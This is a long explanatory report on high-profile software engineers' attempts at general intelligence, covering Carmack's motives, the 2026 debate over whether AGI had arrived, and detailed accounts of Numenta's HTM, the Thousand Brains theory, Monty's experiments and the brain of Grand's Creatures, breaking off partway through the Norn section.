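# Attempts at artificial general intelligence led by prominent software engineers from outside the field, and how they have fared

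## What counts as an outsider's attempt at general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can learn and do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks a person can. Most people who have tried to build one came from AI research. A few were programmers and engineers, already well known for other work, who decided to try it with a small group of their own. John Carmack joined them on 13 November 2019. He had co-founded the games company id Software and made his name with *Doom* and *Quake*, and since 2013 he had been chief technology officer of Oculus, the virtual-reality company that Facebook bought. According to SiliconANGLE's *John Carmack steps down as CTO of Oculus* (2019), he left that job for a part-time consulting role so that he could work on AI.

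Carmack explained in a Facebook post that in games, aerospace and virtual reality he had always had at least a vague idea of what the solution would look like, and he wanted to see how he would do without one. He planned to work from home, "Victorian Gentleman Scientist" style, and recruit his son to help. His second choice of project was cost-effective nuclear fission reactors, which Engadget's *John Carmack takes a step back at Oculus* (2019) noted are not suited to working from home.

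In the key passage, which the programmer Simon Willison copied to his weblog, Carmack said he thought AGI was possible and enormously valuable, and that he had a "non-negligible" chance of contributing something. He concluded, by what he called "a Pascal's Mugging sort of logic", that he ought to take up the problem. In Pascal's mugging, a philosophers' puzzle, a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. If the reward is large enough, multiplying it by even a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is honest gives more than the wallet is worth, so it seems you should hand it over. People usually cite the puzzle as a warning against that kind of arithmetic. But Carmack's reasoning resembles the mugging only if his chance was minuscule. If it was more like one in a hundred, he was making an ordinary bet with a very large prize, and perhaps a good one.

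So a lot depends on the size of the chance, which "non-negligible" leaves vague. One way to estimate it more precisely is to look at what happened to other people who tried the same thing.

### The technical terms

Deep learning is the method behind most of the AI systems now in the news. Engineers train a neural network, a large web of simple arithmetic units arranged in many layers, by gradually adjusting its numerical weights to reduce its errors. A large language model (LLM) is a very large neural network trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions, reason and act. Some of that later training uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions earn reward by trying them and observing the results. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. In practice, it means graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of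 the calculation, and the electricity to run them.

Frontier laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general models, combine all of these ingredients on an enormous scale. Several of the outsiders departed from some part of this approach. A few thought deep learning was the wrong starting point, while others accepted deep learning but doubted that text was the right thing to learn from.

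### Which attempts count

An attempt counts as an outsider's, in the sense relevant to Carmack's attempt, if it meets four criteria. The founder became known for software or engineering, had no earlier research career in AI, and states general intelligence as the aim, rather than a better chatbot or robot arm. The founder also runs his own organisation, so its successes and failures can be traced to his choices rather than an employer's.

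Carmack, who later founded Keen Technologies, meets all four. So do Steve Grand, who programmed the artificial-life game *Creatures*; Peter Voss, a software entrepreneur; and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the workflow-automation company Zapier.

Two others fit loosely. Jeff Hawkins designed the PalmPilot, a handheld computer, so his reputation rests at least as much on hardware as on software, and he had studied the brain for years before founding his company, Numenta. He still belongs because he was known for a product rather than for AI research. François Chollet is harder to classify. He wrote Keras, a widely used deep learning library, and published on how to measure intelligence while at Google, which on a strict reading makes him an insider. But he became known through Keras, and he now works in partnership with Knoop, who clearly qualifies. Leaving Chollet out would split up one of the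 more informative cases.

Because this report covers only prominent engineers, it misses those who worked on AGI alone for years and told nobody. Well-known founders also start with money, contacts and many people who want to work for them, so their results probably overstate the chances of an unknown engineer with the same idea.

Carmack is an outsider with a small team, but these are separate properties. An outsider is someone whose earlier career was in another field, while a small team is a group of up to about thirty people with their own budget and direction. Greg Brockman was an outsider, having been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe before he co-founded OpenAI, but OpenAI is now large. Plenty of career AI researchers, meanwhile, have started small teams. OpenAI's rise is therefore some reason to think that a software engineer can get to the front of the field,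 but it is not evidence that thirty people can. How much thirty people can do is also not fixed. In a passage about game development from April 2025, which Willison also saved, Carmack predicted that AI tools would let smaller teams accomplish more, and the same may hold for research.

An attempt can end in one of four ways, or in some mixture of them:

- general intelligence itself, by the founder's own definition;
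- a component that others adopt, such as an algorithm, a theory or a benchmark (a standard test) that researchers outside the group take up and build on;
- a useful product, which people buy or use but which leaves the science where it was;
- no lasting result.

In 2019 Carmack said he had a chance of "making a difference", and in a tweet that Engadget reproduced he hoped to "make a dent". Building a component that the rest of the field adopted would satisfy either phrase, so judging him only on whether he builds a general intelligence would hold him to more than he promised.

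### The frontier in late 2026

Any such attempt now has to be measured against what the large laboratories have built. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas, in the company's largest training run so far. Astra can operate ordinary software much as a person does, for example to lay out a circuit board in a design program or draft a tax return from a wage statement.

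OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of a desktop computer, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly forty minutes per task, compared with its predecessor's 65.7% at roughly seventy-five minutes. Within days OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a stronger internal model generated the proof and that Astra then formalised and verified it. Anthropic, Google and Meta all announced new models the same week, and TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* noted that Astra trailed Anthropic's Claude in some areas.

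A team of thirty could not pay for a training run like Astra's with an ordinary start-up budget. The chipmaker Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026 alone, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

### The claim that AGI had arrived

Brockman, now OpenAI's president, ended his press briefing on Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era." TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes him: "For me personally, I do think we're there." He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and thought that Astra, or the model before or after it, would cross most people's threshold.

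Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X without hedging that "AGI has arrived". Huang sells the chips that OpenAI trained Astra on, so he is not an impartial judge, though he could still be right. He has also changed his standard. In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). He did not mention that test in his September post, and nobody had yet shown an AI passing it.

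The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, answered both men a week after the launch. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), it objected that neither had given a definition, a test or a threshold, and compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. These include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, and the coffee test, in which it has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Another is a list of ten tasks by the AI critic Gary Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, who would take eight passes as strong evidence of generality.

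The comparison is inconclusive, and the Society says that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." Astra did extremely well on some of the tests and middlingly on others, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard academic questions, on which it scored 57.2%. Nobody had tried it on many of the rest. The Society also warns against crediting Astra with the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, which came from a different model and which outside mathematicians had not yet examined.

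Whether Astra counts as general intelligence depends on which of many definitions you use. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Franzen's (2026) *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while elsewhere the company has written of systems "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the first definition assumes a judgement about which work has value, and that the second leaves open which humans, and smarter at what. In the same article, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales was confident that Astra could not do every trivial thing an eight-year-old can.

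By looser definitions, AGI has already arrived. The writer Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quoted in January, argued that language models qualify because they are general, whereas each earlier AI system did only the one thing its makers had trained it for. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester judged that Astra met the definition of AGI that Forrester had published thirteen months earlier.

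Stricter definitions give a different answer. *A Definition of AGI* requires an AI to match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which it divides into ten abilities adapted from human psychological testing. By this measure, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Marcus and Brundage's list is even stricter in places, since it includes writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which most well-educated adults could not do.

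ARC Prize, the organisation that Knoop and Chollet set up to run a benchmark for general intelligence, asks whether a system can acquire any skill a human can, and as efficiently. Its staff reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 99.9% in one test set-up and 62.7% in another. They called it a major milestone but declined to call it AGI. Two of the outsiders' organisations therefore disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. OpenAI's Brockman announced that it had, and Knoop replied that the evidence was not there yet.

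### Why the definition changes the score

If Astra counts, general intelligence came from one of the largest laboratories in the world, through a language model and a very large training run. Brockman had predicted this in the spring, when he told Big Technology in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate over how far text models could go was over: "it is going to go to AGI." In that case, the small teams that chose another route can no longer be the first to build general intelligence, and the most they can still achieve is a component or a product. An outsider did share in the success, but as a co-founder of a very large organization.

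One possible requirement for general intelligence is continual learning, which means continuing to learn new things without losing what was learned before. Stratechery's interviewer suggested roughly this to Brockman, saying that a language model *learned*, in the past tense, while AGI might be something that keeps learning. Brockman thought the mechanism was a detail. He argued that if a system adapts to you, it makes little difference whether its memory is stored in the network's weights or in notes it writes to itself, and that the notes had already gone "unreasonably far".

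Several of the outsiders treat that detail as the whole problem. Carmack's later work, for example, is about machines that learn video games in real time. *A Definition of AGI* gives some independent support to their choice of problem, because it found that long-term memory storage was the critical weakness of the models it tested. Those models came before Astra, however, so the finding is weaker evidence of how serious the weakness is now. The outsiders could still be first to general intelligence if the weakness remains, but if written notes have overcome it, someone else has found a way around the real problem they chose.

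People can also change their definition of general intelligence to suit their interests. A chip-maker has reason to prefer a looser definition, and a founder whose own approach has stalled has reason to prefer one strict enough to exclude his rivals' systems. The fairest rule is to judge each founder by what he said he was building when he started, before he knew how it would turn out.

This problem affects the other three outcomes much less. You don't need a theory of intelligence to check whether researchers outside Numenta use its algorithms, or whether Peter Voss's company has paying customers.

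## Jeff Hawkins and Numenta: copying the principles of the neocortex

Jeff Hawkins took up artificial general intelligence because he thought he knew where to look for a solution, whereas Carmack wanted a problem whose solution he couldn't yet picture. Hawkins believed that the neocortex, the wrinkled outer sheet of the brain, repeats a single learning procedure many thousands of times, and that anyone who worked out that procedure could write it as software.

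Hawkins trained as an electrical engineer. According to the Computer History Museum's *Jeff Hawkins*, he developed one of the first successful tablet computers, founded Palm Computing in 1992 and later co-founded Handspring, which made the Treo smartphone. In 2002 he returned to neuroscience, an early passion, and founded a research institute that is now the Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience at the University of California, Berkeley. He published his first book on the brain, *On Intelligence*, in 2004. In 2005 he co-founded Numenta to reverse-engineer the neocortex, and in 2021 he published a second book, *A Thousand Brains*.

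Numenta stayed small, with 20 employees in January 2025, when it turned its most ambitious research effort, the Thousand Brains Project, into an independent nonprofit. The nonprofit had seven full-time employees under an executive director, Viviane Clay, whose doctorate is in cognitive computing. Hawkins became a research adviser and board member there and stayed on Numenta's board. The nonprofit took on building a new kind of AI, while Numenta would use what it had learned about the brain to improve deep learning.

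Quach (2024) reported in *The Gates Foundation backs an AI wildcard* that Numenta earned money by selling machine-learning services to businesses with partners such as Intel. Hawkins told her that the Gates Foundation had approached Numenta because it thought current AI had limitations and his approach might help in global health. The foundation's public record of the grant, *Thousand Brains Project* (2024), lists $2,690,496 over 24 months from May 2024. That is about $112,000 a month, enough for a handful of engineers. Nvidia's investment in OpenAI in February 2026 was more than ten thousand times the size of the grant.

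### One circuit, repeated

Hawkins got his central idea from the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle. Different regions of the neocortex do different jobs, such as vision, touch or language, but Mountcastle noticed that the wiring looks much the same everywhere. In 1978 he proposed that the human neocortex grew large by copying one basic unit, the cortical column, and that every column does the same thing to whatever input it gets. In an early 2025 interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 281*), Hawkins compared a column to a small grain of rice and said a human brain has about 150,000 of them, each with 50,000 to 100,000 neurons.

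If all regions of the neocortex work the same way, the engineering job gets much smaller, because a single module, copied often enough and connected to different sensors, would handle both vision and language. The small size of the genome supports this idea, since it leaves little room for separate instructions for every region. So do observations of blind people, in whom parts of the neocortex that normally handle vision respond to touch and sound.

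Many neuroscientists accept some version of this, but not necessarily one as strong as Hawkins's. Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed fifty years of research in *The cortical column: a structure without a function* (2005) and concluded that the column may have no function, partly because some squirrel monkeys lack certain visual columns that others have, with no obvious effect on their sight. Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean argued in *The atoms of neural computation* (2014) that the cortex probably uses a varied set of basic operations, which different regions combine differently. Tamar Makin and John Krakauer re-examined the classic cases of reorganisation, including the evidence from blindness, in *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023) and argued that the regions were mostly using abilities they already had.

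Hawkins grants that evolution adjusts the circuit from place to place. His example is the primary visual cortex, which has extra layers in monkeys and humans that dogs, cats and rats lack. Since the animals without these layers can still see, he infers that the layers aren't essential to seeing. He would rather understand the common part first and study the adjustments later.

Copying the common circuit and leaving out the adjustments to it seems a sensible research strategy. But rats have the common circuit too, and they can't do arithmetic. Hawkins's whole programme depends on why humans are cleverer, which nobody knows. If it is mainly because they have more columns, copying the common part and scaling it up might be enough. If some of the adjustments matter a great deal, an engineer who leaves them out could end up with something like a very large rat brain.

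### Hierarchical temporal memory

Numenta first tried to turn the premise into software with hierarchical temporal memory (HTM). The company rebuilt HTM around 2010, and the later version has three main parts: a way of representing information, a procedure that converts input into that form, and a memory for sequences.

The representation copies the neocortex, where most neurons are silent most of the time. In the interview, Hawkins gave the example of a layer of 5,000 cells with about 100 active, or 2%. HTM typically uses 2,048 simulated cells with 40 switched on, also about 2%. Numenta calls such a pattern a sparse distributed representation. It is "distributed" because no single cell stands for anything by itself, so only the whole set of 40 identifies an input.

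There are about 2.4 × 10⁸⁴ ways to choose 40 cells out of 2,048, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the system will not run out of patterns. But the scheme is useful because two unrelated patterns rarely look alike.

Pick two patterns at random. Each active cell in one has a 40-in-2,048 chance of also being active in the other, so on average they share 40 × 40 ÷ 2,048, or about 0.78 cells. The chance that they share exactly *b* cells is

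C(40, *b*) × C(2008, 40 − *b*) ÷ C(2048, 40)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The first term counts the ways to pick the shared cells from the 40 that are already on, and the second counts the ways to pick the rest from the 2,008 that are off. Put in *b* = 0 and you find that about 45% of random pairs share nothing. Suppose the software treats two patterns as a match whenever they share at least 20 cells. Adding up the formula from 20 to 40 gives a chance of a false match of about one in 4 × 10²⁵. Even if you lower the bar to ten shared cells, it is only about one in 700 million.

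The software can therefore still recognise the pattern when half of the 40 cells fail, with almost no risk of confusing it with an unrelated one. But this calculation assumes that unrelated inputs produce independent random patterns, and real inputs aren't random. HTM is supposed to give similar inputs overlapping patterns, so that it can generalise from one to the other. The combinatorics can't guarantee that it picks up the right similarities, which depends on the next step.

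That step is the spatial pooler, which turns raw input into a pattern of 40 active minicolumns out of 2,048. Minicolumns are thin strings of cells, much smaller than Mountcastle's full columns. Each has potential connections to a random selection of input bits, and each connection has a strength between 0 and 1 and works only above a threshold. The software counts how many working connections each minicolumn has to bits that are on, and the 40 minicolumns with the highest counts become active. These then strengthen their connections to the bits that were on and weaken their connections to those that were off, so they will respond more strongly to similar inputs. A minicolumn that is rarely active gets a temporary bonus, which stops a few minicolumns from dominating.

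The third part learns sequences. Suppose the system has to learn both A-B-C-D and X-B-C-Y. After B and C, it can't predict whether D or Y comes next unless it has kept a record of how the sequence began. HTM does this by giving each minicolumn several cells, often 32. All the cells in a minicolumn respond to the same input, but which cells become active depends on the context. "C after A-B" and "C after X-B" therefore use the same 40 minicolumns but different cells. With one active cell in each minicolumn, there are 32⁴⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, ways to represent a single input.

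Each cell predicts its own firing using lists of other cells that have tended to fire just before it. When enough cells on one of those lists are active, the cell becomes primed. If its minicolumn wins at the next step, the primed cell fires and keeps its neighbours from firing. If no cell in a winning minicolumn was primed, they all fire, which marks the input as unexpected. One of them then forms connections to the cells that were active a moment earlier, so that the same sequence won't be unexpected next time.

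All the learning is local, because each cell changes only its own connections, and it continues with every new input. In deep learning, by contrast, engineers usually train the network on a large shuffled dataset and change it little afterward. HTM can also detect anomalies with almost no extra work. If 30 of the 40 winning minicolumns contained primed cells, the system did not predict a quarter of the input, so the anomaly score is 0.25.

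### How HTM did in tests

*Continuous online sequence learning with an unsupervised neural network model* (2016), by Yuwei Cui, Subutai Ahmad and Hawkins, all at Numenta, tested HTM's sequence memory. One task was to forecast demand for New York taxis. HTM was about as accurate as a long short-term memory network, then the standard deep learning method for sequences, and it adjusted faster when the researchers changed the pattern of demand partway through. This was a respectable result on a small problem, and it supported Numenta's case for continuous learning.

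The better-known test is the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, which Alexander Lavin and Ahmad introduced in 2015. It has 58 data streams, such as server loads and taxi counts, with labels marking the periods when something unusual happened. A detector earns more points for raising the alarm early in those periods and loses points for false alarms. A perfect detector would score 100, and one that raised alarms at random scored 11.

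HTM scored about 70 on the leaderboard Numenta published. An outside entry finished within about a point of it, and many of the other methods were well behind. Numenta had designed the benchmark, chosen the scoring rule and entered its own detector, so the near-tie at the top is weaker evidence for HTM than it appears.

Independent researchers were more critical of the benchmark itself. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed and are Creating the Illusion of Progress* (2021), Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh examined several popular benchmarks, including Numenta's. They found many test problems that one line of code could solve, and many wrong or missing labels. In the taxi data, for example, some holidays were labelled but others that disturbed traffic just as visibly were not, so a detector would lose points for correctly flagging an unlabelled holiday.

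Sebastian Schmidl, Phillip Wenig and Thorsten Papenbrock ran a much larger comparison in *Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (2022), testing 71 detectors, including HTM, on 976 time series. No method was best in every case, and simple methods often did nearly as well as complicated ones. Researchers have since moved to cleaner datasets, including an archive from Keogh's group and TSB-AD, a 2024 benchmark with more than a thousand series.

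Memory use was also a practical obstacle. In *Any questions for Jeff?*, a thread on Numenta's forum, one reply put off the idea of running tens of thousands of HTM models in the cloud because each still needed so much memory. HTM had become one usable anomaly detector among dozens, and was far from a general learning procedure.

### The Thousand Brains theory

By then Hawkins had decided that HTM was incomplete because it could learn what comes next in a sequence but had no representation of where things are. When you reach for a coffee cup, you unconsciously expect a particular sensation at each fingertip, and a chip in the rim would surprise you. You can only expect the right sensations if your brain has some way of tracking where each finger is relative to the cup.

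Hawkins's Thousand Brains theory proposes that each full-sized cortical column stores what it learns in a reference frame, a coordinate system attached to the object. A column gets input from only a small patch of skin or retina, but by keeping track of how that patch moves, it can build a model of the whole object piece by piece. Hawkins suggests that the biological mechanism is that of grid cells, neurons in an older part of the brain that help animals keep track of their position in a room. He thinks evolution reused this mechanism throughout the neocortex, and he cites reports of similar cells there.

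So thousands of columns each hold their own model of a coffee cup, some based on touch and others on vision, and no single place in the brain holds the only one. This is where the theory gets its name. You still see one cup because the columns exchange their best guesses and settle on the object and position that fit all of them, a process Hawkins calls voting. Voting also answers an old objection to his emphasis on movement, that people can recognise a picture flashed too briefly for their eyes to move. In his account, learning an object requires movement, but once many columns have models of it, they can recognise it by combining what each receives in a single glimpse.

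Hawkins thinks even the lowest visual regions can model complete objects, and that the higher ones deal mainly with how objects fit inside other objects. In the standard account of vision, by contrast, early regions detect edges and simple features, later regions combine them, and whole objects appear only near the top of the hierarchy.

Hawkins goes further and says that all knowledge is stored in reference frames, including mathematics and history. In mathematics, concepts might be locations and operations might be movements between them. He told Rutt that he had only parts of the answer, and that he assumed the general claim because the cortex looks the same in the regions that handle abstract thought. The part of the theory that matters most for general intelligence therefore rests on Mountcastle's premise, not on evidence of its own. A coffee cup has a shape and a location, but it's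 much less clear what the coordinates of "democracy" would be, or how a column would move through them.

### Monty

Monty, named after Mountcastle, is the first software version of the theory. Hawkins's team began work on it around 2021 and released the code in November 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use it, including commercially. Ahmad, by then Numenta's chief executive, told Reuters that the technology was "still early" (Nellis, *Numenta, backed by Gates Foundation, releases open-source AI model*). In their white paper on the design, *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), Clay, Niels Leadholm and Hawkins describe Monty as a simple, first-generation implementation.

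The system has three kinds of component. Sensor modules convert raw data, such as a camera's output, into a standard message. Learning modules are modelled on cortical columns. A motor system moves the sensors. The components communicate only through these messages, whose format the team calls the Cortical Messaging Protocol. Every message contains a location and an orientation in space, and can include features such as colour. Because the format is the same for every sense, an engineer can in principle add a touch sensor or an ultrasound probe without changing the learning modules.

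To learn a mug, Monty moves a sensor over it. At each stop, the learning module stores the location on the mug together with the direction in which the surface faces and curves, and any other features there. The finished model is a cloud of these points. Monty writes each observation directly into memory at its place in the model, so it doesn't need to adjust weights gradually.

Recognition is more interesting. Suppose the first observation is a patch of curved surface. That might be the side of the mug or the side of a soup can, the right way up or upside down. Monty begins with a large set of hypotheses, each of which combines an object, a rotation and a location on that object. Then it moves the sensor. For a hypothesis with rotation *R* and a movement *v*, it works out where the sensor should now be on the object:

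new location = old location + *R*⁻¹*v*

The *R*⁻¹ converts the movement from the room's coordinates to the object's. Monty then compares the new observation with what its model has stored near that spot. A good match adds evidence for the hypothesis, and a surface that faces the wrong way subtracts some. A matching colour can add evidence, but a mismatched colour can't subtract any, so Monty can still recognise a mug in an unfamiliar colour. When one hypothesis is far enough ahead of the rest, Monty stops and gives its answer.

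Monty can also choose where to move its sensor. If the two leading candidates are the mug and the soup can, it lines up the two stored models and moves the sensor to the point where they differ most, which will usually be the handle. When there are several learning modules, they vote. One module passes on its hypotheses, shifted by the distance between the two sensors, and the receiving module gives extra weight to its own hypotheses that fit. The modules have to agree on where the mug is as well as on what the object is.

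### The 2025 experiments

Leadholm, Clay and colleagues published the first quantitative tests of Monty in *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025). They used 77 common household objects in a simulator, one at a time. The simulated camera provided colour and depth, but Monty's learning module received information only from small, zoomed-in patches. During training, Monty saw each object from 14 angles, for a total of 1,078 views, and the researchers supplied the object's name and orientation every time. They then tested it under increasingly difficult conditions.

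| Test condition | Correct object | Median error in rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar rotations | 98.6% | 0° |
| Familiar rotations, noisy sensors | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New rotations, noisy sensors | 88.1% | 6° |
| New rotations, noisy sensors, every object blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The last row is the most impressive. Monty had never seen anything like a blue banana, and without their usual colours many of the objects would be hard for a person to tell apart. Guessing would have scored 1.3%. The result suggests that Monty relies mainly on shape, as people do, whereas image-recognition networks tend to rely on surface texture.

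Choosing movements deliberately helped only slightly. In a version of Monty that already followed an object's contours like a fingertip, it raised accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and cut the typical number of steps from 30 to 28. Voting had a larger effect. As the team added sensors and learning modules, Monty needed far fewer steps to reach about the same accuracy.

The researchers also compared Monty with vision transformers, image-recognition networks that share their basic design with LLMs. They restricted Monty to a fixed viewpoint to keep the comparison fair. After a single view of each object, Monty identified about 50% of the objects, compared with about 30% for a transformer trained from scratch. After eight views, Monty reached 88%, although its estimate of an object's orientation was still off by 46 degrees on average. A transformer that had already trained on 14 million other images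 matched Monty at naming objects from few views but estimated their orientation less accurately.

Next the researchers presented the 77 objects one after another, without revisiting any. Monty's accuracy fell only slightly as it learned more objects. The transformer suffered catastrophic forgetting, in which learning each new object destroyed what it had learned about earlier ones.

That is a real advantage, and it concerns a weakness in language models that several of the outsiders want to fix. But part of it comes from how the researchers set up the task. Monty starts a new model for each new object, and labels specified which model to update during training, so there was little for a new object to overwrite. Leadholm and colleagues anticipate a version of this objection and reply that Monty's memory is small, with about 4 million stored numbers compared with the transformer's 86 million,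 and that an earlier, similar system resisted forgetting with a fixed amount of memory. They left for later the harder problem for a continual learner, which is deciding without labels whether an object is new or one it already knows.

Training Monty took about 528 million times fewer arithmetic operations than training the transformer that had seen 14 million images. Almost all of that gap comes from the transformer's earlier training, in which it went through those images 90 times, for a total of 1.26 billion image passes. Anyone can download the pretrained network and reuse it for thousands of other tasks, so counting all of its earlier training towards recognizing 77 household objects overstates Monty's advantage. The transformer trained from scratch is a fairer comparison for compute. Monty also used several orders of magnitude fewer operations than that one, and it was more accurate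 after few views.

Recognition also takes computation, and the amount grows in proportion to the number of objects Monty knows. At that rate, a system that knew 77,000 objects would need about a thousand times as much computation to recognise one as a system that knew 77. The researchers expect future versions to merge models that share parts, which would reduce the computation, but they haven't built that yet.

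The experiments did not test objects that move or change, objects made of other objects, learning without labels, voting between different senses, or any action that alters the world. They all ran in simulation, with no background clutter. They also did not compare Monty with the systems roboticists use to find an object's position from its 3D shape, which would be closer rivals than a general image classifier. The experiments show that Monty learns the shapes of rigid objects quickly, with little computation and without much forgetting, which is useful but a small part of what the neocortex does.

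### The project in 2026

The team has since been working on some of the gaps. *The Legend of Monty* (2025), a Thousand Brains Project talk by Clay, covers work on compositional models, object behaviour, planning and medical ultrasound, as well as a robot hackathon. The ultrasound work fits the Gates Foundation's interest in health. Clay suggests that software like Monty could tell an untrained person in a remote clinic how to move the probe and what it is showing.

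Hawkins set three goals for 2026 in Thousand Brains Project's *2026 and Beyond* (2025): a larger community, a platform for other developers, and more capabilities. According to the summary of Thousand Brains Project's *Q2 Roadmap and Q1 Review* (2026), by April the team had merged 197 changes into Monty's code in a single quarter, built a working prototype that connects Monty to the physics simulator MuJoCo, finished a research prototype of a sensor module for flat images, and hired another software engineer. The summary also mentions improvements to compositional modelling but gives no new test scores.

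This looks like a healthy small software project, but not one that is about to produce general intelligence. When the team took questions for Thousand Brains Project's *Meet Monty 2026* (2025), people asked how soon Monty would be able to learn language, how it would extend to abstract thought, and whether there was reason to think it would scale. Clay had told Rutt that the goal was a system that could do anything the neocortex can do, and all of those questions were about how far Monty still was from that goal. The Gates grant was due to run out in May 2026.

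### Two decades without a general system

Yann LeCun made the main criticism as early as 2014, when he was director of AI research at Facebook. FastML's *yann lecuns answers from the reddit ama* records his view that Hawkins had the right intuition and philosophy. LeCun agreed that future AI would be hierarchical and learn by predicting what comes next. But he thought Hawkins and Dileep George, a Numenta co-founder who had left to start another company, had "greatly underestimated the difficulty of reducing these conceptual ideas to practice." As far as LeCun could tell, nobody had shown HTM getting close to the state of the art on any serious task.

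He has mostly been proved right since then. Language models did show that prediction is enormously powerful, but they learn from text through exactly the kind of training Hawkins rejected. Numenta now sells a product for running those models on ordinary processors, called NuPIC, a name it had earlier given to its HTM software.

Rutt put the problem to Hawkins and Clay more gently, asking about classic demonstrations of general learning, such as picking up Atari games by watching them. He suggested that learning them much faster than deep learning does might impress people. Clay answered that Atari games involve moving balls, and Monty couldn't yet model moving objects. The team was looking for early applications in sensing instead. She also thought critics should remember the size of the goal, since most people are satisfied if a vision system recognises objects and don't expect it to read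 too.

Hawkins answered that he would rather solve the hard problems than build demos. He compared the project to the work of Alan Turing and John von Neumann, who laid the foundations of computing when it had almost no practical results. The comparison is generous to Hawkins, because Turing proved in 1936 that a single machine could carry out any computation that any machine of its kind could. Nothing comparable shows that reference frames are enough for language or mathematics, and Hawkins still relies on the cortex's uniform appearance to support that claim.

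Hawkins also compared his AI forecast with one he made in the early days of handheld computers, when he told audiences that billions of people would own one. His marketing chief begged him to stop because he sounded like an idiot. That forecast turned out to be right, and he says he feels just as sure about AI. But it was about what people would buy once the parts got small and cheap, so its success is only weak evidence for his AI forecast, which is about how the brain works.

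It would be unfair to count all the years since 2005 as a trial of Hawkins's current idea, because fewer than ten full-time staff have been working on Monty and its code has been public only since late 2024. Hawkins said in the interview that he didn't expect the remaining work to take another 20 years. Nobody has tried the approach with substantial resources, so it hasn't been shown to fail under those conditions.

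That defence gets weaker over time, and outsiders have had a reason not to rush to supply the resources. Deep learning attracted money because each larger network did visibly better than the last. Hawkins's theory also implies that more columns should produce more intelligence, but so far adding learning modules has made Monty faster but no more accurate at recognising household objects.

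## Steve Grand and Peter Voss: two attempts begun before deep learning

Steve Grand, a British games programmer, wanted to start with a whole animal, whereas Hawkins wanted to copy the neocortex and leave out most of the rest. According to Times Higher Education's *The self-taught star* (1998), Grand had two A levels and had taught himself biology when he decided to build an ecosystem inside a computer and sell it as a game. The game, *Creatures*, came out in 1996 and had sold 600,000 copies by October 1998. Players raise furry animals called Norns and teach them to look after themselves.

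Grand asked Dave Cliff, an artificial-life researcher at the University of Sussex, to evaluate the software. Cliff was impressed enough to join as a consultant. He and Grand wrote a technical description of the software with Anil Malhotra, who worked at the same games company as Grand. They presented a version of it at a research conference in 1997.

### Inside a Norn

In *Creatures*, Grand, Cliff and Malhotra (1996) describe a brain of about 1,000 simulated neurons with roughly 5,000 connections. The neurons are grouped into nine lobes, and all those in a lobe follow the same rules.

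A Norn's senses are mostly simplified. When a ball is in its line of sight, the software switches on the neuron that stands for "ball" rather than computing an image on a retina. Two lobes handle attention. Each object's neuron adds up how strongly and how often that object has stimulated the Norn lately, and these neurons suppress one another. The Norn looks at the object whose neuron is strongest and directs its next action at that object.

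Most of the remaining neurons work out what to do. About 128 sensory signals feed a lobe of 640 "concept" cells. Each cell takes input from between one and four signals and fires only when all of them are active, so one might respond to "hungry" and another to "hungry and looking at food". The number of possible combinations is

C(128, 1) + C(128, 2) + C(128, 3) + C(128, 4) = 11,017,632

and 640 cells can cover hardly any of them. The cells start with random connections and latch on to combinations that actually occur. A cell that repeatedly takes part in reward or punishment keeps its combination. The others gradually lose their connections and go looking for something else.

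The concept cells feed 16 decision cells, one for each thing a Norn can do, such as walking west or activating the object in front of it. The weight of each connection records how well that action has turned out in that situation. Each decision cell adds up its inputs, and the creature takes the action whose cell has the highest total.

The cleverest part of the design is the chemistry that changes those weights. For each need, such as hunger or the avoidance of pain, the creature has a chemical whose concentration measures how pressing the need is. Grand and colleagues call these needs drives. Events in the world release other chemicals, which take part in two kinds of reaction:

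drive raiser → drive + punishment

drive reducer + drive → reward

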